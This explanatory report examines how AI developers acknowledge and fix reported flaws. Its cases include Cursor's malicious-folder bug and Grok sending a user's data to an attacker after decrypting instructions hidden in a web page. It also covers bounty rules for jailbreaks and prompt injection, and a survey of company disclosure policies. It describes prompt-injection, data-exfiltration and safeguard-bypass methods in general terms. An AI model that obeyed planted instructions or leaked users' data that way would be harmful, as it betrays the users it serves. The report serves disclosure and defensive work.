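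According to press reports, a spokesperson also said Cursor had addressed the flaw on July 13, the day before Mindgard's post. Ofonagoro (2026) likewise wrote in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* that the patch came shortly before publication. If so, it is odd that Cursor did not mention it on July 15. The newest release The Hacker News could find dated from July 10, so Cursor may have changed its code on July 13 but not yet released it. In August, Cursor added to its statement that the editor no longer ran planted programs of this kind, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. This was a fix because Cursor had changed the underlying behavior.

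The acknowledgment lag was one day, since Cursor confirmed on July 15 that the flaw existed, though it disputed whose responsibility it was. But this confirmation came 212 days after the private report.

### Responsibility for a malicious folder

Cursor's argument about responsibility has some merit, because people who download files from strangers take a risk and no editor can make every file safe. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) answers that customers can share responsibility only for decisions they know they are making. Programmers open unfamiliar projects to inspect them and do not expect doing so to run anything. Workspace Trust was also off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard added that Cursor had not shown that the setting stopped this attack.

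Mindgard has the better argument. A company can reasonably refuse to pay for a certain type of report and still fix the flaw, as Cursor eventually did. Cursor did much the same with another flaw that summer, fixing it in three days and then closing the report as informative (Mascellino, 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*).

Other developers had also disagreed about this type of flaw. The security firm Cymulate had found it in several AI coding tools and published its findings on June 4, so attackers could have read about the general technique almost six weeks before Mindgard's post. OpenAI rejected the report about its Codex app, reasoning that an attacker who could plant the program must already have access to the computer. Google accepted the report about its Gemini tool, and GitHub paid a bounty but later lowered the severity rating. None of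 the three had released a fix when Cymulate published. Cursor had rejected Cymulate's report about its command-line tool after eight days.

Cursor's silence also lost it business, at least briefly. In the Cursor forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a customer wrote that their company's security team had stopped people from using Cursor after the news broke. The team could not find an official statement naming a fixed version, and most security reviews would not accept press articles instead. The customer's own tests suggested that the flaw was already fixed. A Cursor employee later confirmed this in the thread and called the complaint about communication "fair feedback".

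A CVE entry appeared on July 17 with severity scores of 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10 on two different scales, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute. The record in MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) links to an advisory from the outside firm VulnCheck but none from Cursor. The record named only version 3.2.16, the one Mindgard had tested, so the customer could not tell from it which version was safe.

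### Grok's encrypted instructions

On June 3, 2026, Adversa AI, which sells security software for AI agents, told xAI that a web page could make Grok leak a user's data. The user only had to ask Grok to summarize the page. The attacker's instructions were encrypted, so filters that scan text could not read them. Grok decrypted them with its own programming tools and followed them. It sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation, without asking permission or showing a warning.

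Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that Adversa reported to xAI both directly and through xAI's HackerOne program. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a mitigation, and it did not answer Adversa's follow-up messages of August 4 and August 10. The attack still worked on August 19, and on August 20 Adversa published a description without the working attack text. The disclosure window was 78 days, 12 short of the customary 90.

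xAI had received similar reports before. In 2024, Rehberger showed that Grok could leak data through pictures in X's iPhone app, much as ChatGPT had, according to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. Rehberger answered xAI's questions for weeks, but the company closed all of the reports as "Informational", as Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, recounts. Grok's willingness to send private data to a stranger's server was therefore public in 2024. Only the use of encryption was new in 2026.

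Most of the evidence for the 2026 leak comes from Adversa, which also advertises that its product blocks the attack. Adversa released a video of the leak. The Ars Technica article *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* reported that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists passwords among the stolen data. Adversa's description does not, although Grok would presumably leak a password that a user had typed into the conversation.

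Adversa also used encrypted instructions to jailbreak Google's Gemini, but did not report this to Google, whose disclosure program excludes jailbreaks. By August the jailbreak worked much less often. Adversa could not tell whether Google had updated its filters or changed the model.

The data leak did not work on Gemini. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky told The Register that Gemini's programming tool had no access to outside websites (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, 2026). This suggests that xAI could have reduced the danger by limiting which sites Grok could contact, without retraining it. Adversa similarly recommends that an AI agent ask the user before it sends anything to a new address. A limit on sites would make Grok less convenient for people who want it to browse freely, but xAI could have imposed one temporarily.

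xAI has made no known public statement about the leak. If it has made none, the acknowledgment lag had reached 107 days by December 5, 2026. The present state of the flaw is unclear. xAI could have blocked the attack after August without telling anyone, and because Adversa withheld the working text, few outsiders can check.

### Publishing before a repair exists

Security researchers were already arguing thirty years ago about whether to publish vulnerabilities. Supporters of full disclosure said companies would not fix their software without public criticism. Companies replied that publication led to attacks on users who had no patch. Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, recommends a talk in which Kendra Albert argues that the resulting compromise has gone wrong, because legal agreements now silence researchers while companies remain free to do nothing.

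Coordinated disclosure depends partly on the threat of publication. SC Media describes full disclosure as the fallback if a company refuses to take responsibility. A company has less reason to hurry if it expects a researcher to wait indefinitely, and letting one deadline pass makes the next less believable. Mindgard was considerate to wait, but Cursor may have concluded for months that nothing would happen.

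The security consultancy SRLabs advises researchers who get no reply to keep to their proposed schedule, ask an independent coordinator to mediate, and send the report to a national computer emergency response team. It recommends full disclosure only as a last resort, and without exploit code. Mindgard's published timeline lists no coordinator apart from HackerOne, which Cursor was paying to run its bounty program. CERT/CC might have gotten no better response from Cursor, but it could have published a neutral notice for customers to cite.

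Leaving out the exploit helps only if the flaw is hard to reproduce. Mindgard could describe the Cursor flaw in one sentence, and one of the precautions it recommended to companies was blocking the kind of file an attacker would plant. A warning specific enough to be useful would have revealed the method. Adversa, by contrast, could warn people that Grok was unsafe to use on unfamiliar web pages without publishing the exploit text, though its explanation was detailed enough to help a skilled attacker get started.

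The case for publishing is strongest when users can protect themselves once they know about a weakness. Cursor's customers could open unfamiliar projects elsewhere, and Grok's users could avoid asking it to summarize pages they did not trust. The case is also stronger when attackers probably know about the weakness already. They could have known in all three cases where the researchers published first, because Samoilenko had described the ChatGPT weakness in April 2023, Rehberger had described leaks from Grok in 2024, and Cymulate had described the Cursor technique in June 2026.

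None of the researchers reports that anyone used these flaws against real users. That is only slightly reassuring, because a victim might never find out. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks on conventional software can increase enormously after a flaw is disclosed.

Publication did not reliably prompt a response either. OpenAI acted within nine days of Rehberger's December post, but it took no visible action for eight months after Samoilenko's. OpenAI may have acted quickly in the later case because the post showed a danger in a product it had just launched, or it may already have been building the check. Cursor answered Mindgard within a day of publication, but xAI is not known to have answered Adversa.

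Cursor may have responded more to the prospect of publication than to publication itself. If the July 13 date is correct, Cursor changed its code after Mindgard told HackerOne it planned to publish, but before the post appeared. It is unclear whether HackerOne passed the warning on. If it did, Cursor had up to six weeks to say that a fix was coming, which would have given Mindgard a good reason to wait until users could install it.

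## How disclosure rules for AI formed

Mindgard's 90-day deadline and Cursor's bug bounty followed customs from conventional software. AI companies adopted those customs in the 2020s, but many excluded the flaws most specific to AI, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Since 2024, a few companies have paid for reports of the most serious jailbreaks, mostly through programs open only to selected researchers.

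### Deadlines and bounties for software

CERT, the center now known as CERT/CC, opened in 1988. In its early years it generally kept vulnerabilities private until the vendor had a patch, so vendors had little reason to hurry. In 1993, critics of this practice started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish full details. In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise under which it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed.

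Google's Project Zero, which began in 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, and Microsoft complained that a rigid deadline had put customers at risk. Project Zero soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a fix.

Ninety days became the usual period before public disclosure, and Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* still described it as typical in 2026. Some researchers allow less time if a company ignores them. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, treats a vendor as unresponsive after 15 days without a reply and publishes after 45, according to its *Responsible disclosure policy*.

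Bug bounties reward the person who finds a flaw rather than putting pressure on the company, as deadlines do. In 1995, Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its web browser, and large technology companies later made the practice common. A bounty gives hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. It also gives the company some control, because the company decides which flaws qualify and can ask the finder to stay quiet in return for payment.

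### OpenAI's bounty of April 2023

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on April 11, 2023. It offered $200 to $20,000 per flaw through the platform Bugcrowd. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that hundreds of people signed up, and that they found 14 flaws within 24 hours.

OpenAI's bug bounty program covered conventional security flaws but not the behavior of the company's models. Four weeks before launching it, OpenAI had admitted in its GPT-4 report that jailbreaks still existed. The company explained that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reports. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure* (2023) attributes the exclusion to the complexity of fixing such issues.

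That was a reasonable argument against paying. A company normally pays for a bug once, repairs it and rejects later reports as duplicates. Users kept rewording the DAN prompt, so OpenAI could have ended up paying for each version. But the argument concerns only payment. OpenAI could have refused to pay and told its business customers that a well-known jailbreak still worked.

Google expanded its bug bounty to AI products in October 2023. In *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, a post in Dark Reading, Google linked the change to voluntary commitments it had made at the White House that July. Google would not pay for harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as getting a chatbot to give an answer anyone could find online (Google, 2023). It sent copyright complaints to a separate channel.

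Google also excluded issues it already knew about. Most bounties have a similar rule so that companies don't pay repeatedly for the same discovery. But the rule also means a company can reject a researcher's report as already known even if it never told the public about the flaw.

Google opened a separate bounty program for AI flaws in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for reports of such flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google still encouraged people to report these issues but did not think a bounty was the right way to handle them.

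### Payments for universal jailbreaks

In August 2024, Anthropic instead offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defines this as a jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This definition partly addresses OpenAI's objection, because it gives Anthropic a clear test for when to pay and excludes the endless minor variations.

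Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. This was probably an overstatement, since Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it already ran an invitation-only program that paid people for finding safety problems in its released models.

The new program tested a safety system that Anthropic had not yet released, as did its successor, which offered up to $25,000 and ended on May 18, 2025. If Anthropic blocks a jailbreak found this way before release, it never becomes a publicly known flaw, so there is no acknowledgment lag to measure. This is the best outcome for users, but it does nothing about the jailbreaks already circulating on Reddit or Discord.

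On May 22, 2025, Anthropic began inviting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or other public forums, if the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats. It announced this in an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). People can submit these reports through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form.

OpenAI also began paying for biology jailbreaks. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company asked researchers for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

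Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most flaws, because a working prompt might help someone make a weapon and the public could do little to protect itself. But outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks the participants have found or how quickly OpenAI has blocked them.

### The terms in 2026

OpenAI partly reversed its 2023 position on March 25, 2026, by opening a public bounty for safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak data or do something harmful. The image leak that Rehberger reported in April 2023, the same month OpenAI opened its first bounty, would probably qualify if it worked on a current agent.

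The hijacking has to work at least half the time. This requirement helps OpenAI confirm reports, but an attack can be dangerous at a much lower success rate. If an attacker emails 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, an attack that works 10% of the time would succeed against about 100 of them.

OpenAI's public program still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This test is close to its 2023 reasoning, but OpenAI now applies it to individual reports instead of excluding model safety altogether.

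Anthropic similarly excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main bounty and asks people to email those reports instead. The bounty's terms date from May 7, 2026, the same day Anthropic closed its older disclosure program and directed new reports to the bounty.

| Program | What it covers | Jailbreaks | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and some other safety flaws | Excluded | Public |
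| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety test | Up to $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic main bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded, but accepted by email | Public |
| Anthropic Fable 5 program, July 2026 | Possible cybersecurity jailbreaks | Accepted for review | Security researchers, through HackerOne |

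Anthropic also acknowledged in its main terms that people had found ways around the permission prompts its coding tool, Claude Code, shows before running commands. It wrote that it was working on a broader fix and would probably close new reports as duplicates in the meantime. Like OpenAI's 2023 remark about prompt injection in its ChatML document, this acknowledgment was public but appeared in a place meant for specialists, where few users are likely to see it.

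In the same terms, Anthropic assigns some risks to users. Claude Code has a mode that lets it edit any file in the working folder without asking, and other software might then run those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose to turn the mode on. Cursor made a similar argument about malicious folders, but Anthropic's is more convincing because Cursor's users had only opened a folder.

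A company can pay for a vulnerability report without telling its users about the vulnerability. The security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and steal the keys to online accounts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so people using older versions had no official warning. Such a payment shows that the company took the report seriously, but it is private and does not end an acknowledgment lag.

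OpenAI's rules on CVE numbers have a similar effect. OpenAI generally does not reserve a number for a flaw on its own servers, where much of ChatGPT runs, presumably because customers don't need to install anything after a fix. But Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though it had already fixed the flaw on its servers.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Companies that accept reports of jailbreaks also have to decide which ones are urgent. Conventional software has a common severity scale, but in June 2026 Anthropic pointed out that AI companies had no equivalent. It added that governments had no agreed standard for when to intervene. Earlier that month, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for all users after the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

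Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in July, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do scores zero overall, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the vulnerability, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

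The score also includes points for discoverability, with a jailbreak getting full points if it is public and none if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a researcher who stays quiet may get a lower rating and therefore a slower response. Anthropic can raise a rating if it thinks the formula understates the risk, but cannot lower it.

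Anthropic promised to begin mitigating the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but did not promise to notify its users.

### The policies of 264 AI companies

The best evidence about ordinary practice comes from Piao and colleagues, who studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose companies from nine of the research firm Gartner's product categories, from model providers to coding assistants and data analysis platforms, and left out those that only put a chatbot on their website.

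The researchers searched for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, where companies typically list a security contact. They found 168 policies or contact pages. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers sorted the relevant passages by topic. To check the method, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages and mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement).

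They also found older versions of the 48 policies in the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' records, and identified 205 changes related to AI. Finally, they compared the policies with research papers from four major security conferences and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in the sample.

Thirty-six percent of the companies had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Model providers did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking one. The researchers suggest that attackers may find those products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

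Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to commit to a schedule for responding to reports. About 65% did, compared with 31% of other policies. The commitments ranged from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible". The study did not test whether companies kept these promises to finders.

Among the policies that named a particular type of flaw, acceptance varied widely.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
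|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many questions and studying its answers. Companies may readily accept reports of it because they could lose valuable intellectual property themselves. Only 3 of the 11 policies that named jailbreaking accepted reports of it. These numbers are small, so a few companies changing their terms could noticeably alter the percentages.

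Rewards differed less consistently between AI flaws and other flaws. Of the 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for both. Nine generally paid more for AI flaws, often because the company considered its AI products core assets, and four paid less.

The researchers sorted the 264 companies into three groups. They called 46 proactive because their policies explained how to report AI flaws, and 115 silent because their policies did not mention AI. They called the other 103 restrictive, which is misleading because only seven of them explicitly refused reports about AI, while 96 had no reporting channel.

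A silent company may still repair AI flaws. Cursor was in the silent group but had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The study predates OpenAI's safety bounty, so its description of OpenAI as sending AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel is out of date.

### How far the policies lagged

Researchers published the first paper on model extraction in 2016. Piao and colleagues found no policy from before 2023 that explicitly accepted reports of it. Google and Microsoft both began explicitly accepting them that year, about seven years after the first paper, even though model extraction and a related attack made up a quarter of the AI security papers at the four conferences from 2020 to 2024.

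For seven years, researchers had to guess whether companies would welcome a report about model extraction. Boucher's group had to make a similar guess about Bad Characters in 2021. Companies could still have accepted a report under their general rules, dealt with it through a private bounty or found the problem themselves, so the delay does not mean that they ignored model extraction.

The changes became much more frequent after ChatGPT appeared. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel company Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems from its bounty. Seven companies made changes in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. Those two years accounted for 70% of the mentions of AI in policies, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers.

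The study gives two dates for when the project-management company Asana added prompt injection to its policy: June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Both are more than two years before Willison coined the term, so Asana probably added it much later. Asana accepts such reports only if manipulating the AI has a "measurable security impact" on the company.

The error matters because Piao and colleagues cite the Asana note as evidence that companies responded to prompt injection faster than to model extraction. They may still be right, since several companies changed their policies soon after ChatGPT's release. But without the Asana date, the study does not establish how quickly the first company responded.

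Other figures also conflict. The number of incidents is 320 in one place and 319 in another, and the number of academic papers is 260 in the abstract but 359 in the methods description. The acceptance rate for hallucinations is 17% in the introduction, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%. None of these differences changes the main results.

The comparison with incidents has a larger weakness because the AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists can see an offensive answer more easily than a data leak that a company has quietly repaired. This may exaggerate the gap between the 41% of incidents that involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation and the 5% of companies that accepted reports about such problems. The papers have the opposite bias because they come from security conferences and so favor technical attacks.

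### Whether AI flaws need their own rules

Some people think existing disclosure rules are enough because companies should judge a flaw by its result. In their view, a company should repair a flaw that leaks private data whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. The study offers some support for this, since policies accepted 91% of the AI flaws they defined by their effect on security, such as unauthorized access to data.

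Piao and colleagues also support this position by comparing chatbots to spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the spelling of abusive or false text. People who expect a chatbot to refuse such work want something that software security never covered, and a security team may be the wrong group to provide it.

They also suggest that most companies seem to hold this view, since 82% have no rules specific to AI. That is weak evidence, because a company with no policy may not have thought about it. Nearly half of the 82% had no reporting channel at all.

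The argument for separate rules is that many AI flaws can't be repaired in the usual way. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behavior comes from its training, and retraining it may not remove the problem. The study quotes OpenAI as saying that model flaws are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI's statement, as quoted in the study, refers to "model security issues", whereas the 2023 version referred to model safety. The difference matters because "security" could cover prompt injection as well as offensive answers.

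Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the session of the person using it and because preventing all of them may be infeasible. The first reason is sound when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but weaker when someone uses a jailbreak to plan an attack on other people. That is why OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons.

In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google also argued that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" to explain why abuse has its own program. Google means that it should often keep a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse, and the program accepts reports of such risks. Piao and colleagues used part of Google's sentence as their title, but they treat it as a reason for excluding content safety.

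Other companies gave more practical reasons. Eight said there was too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the behavior was hard to reproduce. Language model behavior can be difficult to reproduce. In the book-extraction study, for example, one attack took thousands of attempts.

The existing rules seem adequate for flaws like EchoLeak and the Grok data leak, where an attacker steals something and the company can block the route. They are poorly suited to Sydney's hostility and ChatGPT's flattery, which involved no attacker and broke no security rule. A user who noticed one of those flaws would have gained little from a security bounty. Separate rules are most useful for this second kind of flaw.

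### Transluce's rules for behavioral flaws

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for its own discoveries. The policy, dated August 27, 2026, separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws".

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely regarded as undesirable. Attackers must be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. The category includes conventional security flaws and the most serious failures of a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw.

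Behavioral flaws include sycophancy, deception, manipulation and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep people from choosing a safer product.

Under these rules, the lack of a simple fix is a reason to publish sooner. In 2023, OpenAI gave the same reason for excluding model safety issues from its bug bounty. The two positions are compatible, because a company can decline to pay for reports of a flaw it cannot repair while an evaluator warns people about it. But if the company doesn't disclose the flaw either, the public depends entirely on the evaluator for warning.

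The rules would have worked well for ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025. Attackers had little to gain from learning about it, and users could have treated the chatbot's praise with more suspicion, so waiting 60 days to disclose it would have helped nobody.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. It has no known general fix, so it doesn't meet part of Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability. But a particular exploit can steal data, and a developer can often block it. Transluce could treat the exploit as a security vulnerability and publish the general weakness immediately, but the policy leaves that decision to Transluce.

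The policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, and may keep some test prompts private to check whether a developer has repaired the wider problem or only blocked the published examples. It may also skip the advance warning if a developer retaliates against researchers or does not offer safe harbor (a promise not to take action against those who follow its testing rules). A nondisclosure agreement that Transluce has signed in exchange for special access to a model may override the policy.

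Transluce designed its disclosure policy to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find, so developers know in advance how an evaluator will act. The requirement applies only to evaluators, so a developer that receives a report can still take as long as it likes to acknowledge the flaw.

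### Anthropic's deadlines for other companies

AI companies now find vulnerabilities as well as receive reports of them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software, and by November 2, 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. That share could still rise, since many of the reports may have been recent, but the figures show how much work the projects' maintainers face.

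Anthropic has allowed 90 days before publication. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter targets from January 1, 2027. Anthropic will then aim to share details after 30 days for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and after 45 days for others, or as soon as a patch is out. If attackers are already using a vulnerability, the target is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or seven if attacks are under way.

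Thirty days is short for conventional software. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's program typically take more than three months to release a fix, although they may be working to its 120-day deadline. Anthropic can help vendors somewhat by having people check each finding and by suggesting a patch where possible. A shorter deadline also makes sense if attackers have similar AI tools and could find the same vulnerability.

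Anthropic may not always keep to its deadlines. In June 2026, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings were missing from Anthropic's public list despite having passed the 90-day limit. Another 168 were due to reach the limit within 30 days. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, so the missing entries did not necessarily break it, but a maintainer might reasonably wonder how firm the new deadlines will be.

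The rules are quite different when someone reports a flaw to Anthropic.

| | Anthropic reports a flaw to others, from 2027 | Others report a flaw to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First response | After 15 days of silence, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator | Anthropic promises to confirm receipt within three business days |
| Time before publication | 30 or 45 days | No fixed period |
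| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | No separate period |
| If the two sides disagree on severity | Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer | Anthropic decides whether a vulnerability exists |

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to make its "best efforts" to keep the finder informed, but sets no general deadline for a repair. It supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have written notice from Anthropic. Its bounty terms contain the same request and refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

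Some of this difference is justified. Anthropic can repair its own servers without waiting for anyone to install an update, whereas users of open-source software need a public notice before they know to update. Anthropic also cannot promise to fix some weaknesses in its models by a certain date.

A publication deadline does not require a fix. Anthropic plans to publish high-severity vulnerabilities in other people's software after 30 days even if they are unpatched, presumably because it thinks defenders are better off knowing. Its own customers could also benefit from knowing about unpatched vulnerabilities in its products.

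## What explains the delays

The table covers the 11 flaws from the case sections. "Open" means the developer has made no known public acknowledgment, so any figure given is a minimum.

| Flaw | Private notice | First public report | Acknowledgment | First mitigation | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, five companies | 2021, exact date unknown | June 18, 2021 (April for zero-width characters) | None known | Google Translate only, by December 2023 | Open, at least 29 months |
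| Prompt injection in GPT-3 | May 3, 2022 | September 5, 2022 | March 1, 2023 | Partial, March 1, 2023 | At most 177 days |
| Sydney's hostility | None known | November 23, 2022 | February 15, 2023 | February 17, 2023 | 84 days |
| DAN | None known | December 15, 2022 | None known | Date unknown, by November 6, 2023 | Open (89 days for jailbreaks in general) |
| ChatGPT image leak | Early April 2023 | By April 14, 2023 | None known | Partial, by December 21, 2023 | Open, at least 251 days |
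| ChatGPT training data | August 30, 2023 | November 28, 2023 | January 8, 2024, for memorization only | Partial, probably before publication | At most 41 days |
| ChatGPT's flattery | None known | April 24, 2025, at the earliest | April 27, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | At most 3 days |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | January 2025 | June 11, 2025 | About June 11, 2025 | May 2025 | Probably a day at most |
| Grok's image edits | None known | About December 29, 2025 | January 14, 2026, by implication | Partial, January 8 or 9, 2026 | About 16 days |
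| Cursor's malicious folders | December 15, 2025 | July 14, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | July or August 2026 | 1 day |
| Grok data leak | June 3, 2026 | August 20, 2026 | None known | None known | Open, at least 107 days |

The median lag is 84 days, which is the lag for Sydney. Measuring Sydney's lag from the February 2023 launch instead of the forum complaint lowers the median to 41 days. Neither figure represents the industry, because well-known cases are not a random sample.

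Cursor acknowledged its flaw 212 days after receiving the report, and Microsoft acknowledged EchoLeak at least 131 days after receiving that report, although both have short lags in the last column. A short lag can mean that a developer responds quickly to publicity, even if it responds slowly to researchers.

### Admission and repair

A developer can admit a flaw before it can fix it, because an admission takes only a sentence from someone with the authority to speak for the company. Repairs vary in difficulty. OpenAI could undo most of ChatGPT's flattery in about a day because it had an older model ready, but nobody knows how to remove a language model's vulnerability to prompt injection.

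Developers often mitigated a vulnerability without acknowledging it, or acknowledged one without fixing it. OpenAI mitigated DAN and the image leak, and Google made its translator more robust, but neither company is known to have publicly acknowledged these problems. OpenAI acknowledged prompt injection in 2023 and still has no fix for it.

Problems inside a company can explain why it did not know about a flaw before publication, but they explain much less once reporters have asked for comment. Reporters asked OpenAI about DAN and the training-data attack, so somebody there had presumably heard of each flaw, and the company still chose not to discuss them.

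### Lost reports

Some reports never reach the developer. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a leak in the log viewer that OpenAI's business customers use to review conversations. A business could block a malicious reply before its user saw it, but when one of its programmers later opened the conversation in the viewer, the viewer loaded an image from the attacker's site and leaked the user's data.

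PromptArmor, which monitors the AI tools that companies buy, reported a flaw to OpenAI on November 17, 2025, through Bugcrowd, which sorts such reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor spent more than a week answering questions before the report was closed on December 4 as not applicable. It then published its findings. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, 2026, 66 days after it was filed. According to PromptArmor, OpenAI had not seen the original report.

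The leak closely resembled the 2023 ChatGPT image leak, so OpenAI's security staff might have recognized it. PromptArmor is more forgiving and says prompt injection reports are hard to sort into existing categories. Sydney's case was similar, since the support agent who answered the complaint did not recognize the product.

Researchers can also have trouble working out where to report a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, finds that even experienced AI researchers struggle with this. In May 2026, PromptArmor emailed OpenAI about a flaw in its Google Sheets extension that let an attacker steal a user's spreadsheets. According to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, it received an automated reply about the reporting channel and answered that it preferred email. It sent two reminders, heard nothing and published after 17 days. The email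 may have gone outside the channel that OpenAI's staff normally monitored, and 17 days was a short wait.

The training-data attack doesn't fit this explanation. Nasr and colleagues thanked OpenAI for helping to mitigate the vulnerability, so their report had reached people who could act on it. OpenAI still made no known public statement about the exploit.

### Policy exclusions

Cursor's case partly supports the idea that scope rules cause delay, because Cursor still called the flaw out of scope when it finally acknowledged it. However, the out-of-scope verdict on Mindgard's report in January had caused a delay of only about a day.

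Scope rules matter less when a company learns of a flaw outside its bounty program. Security bounties do not cover flaws like ChatGPT's flattery, but OpenAI admitted the problem within three days because users were complaining in public and the company was watching their feedback.

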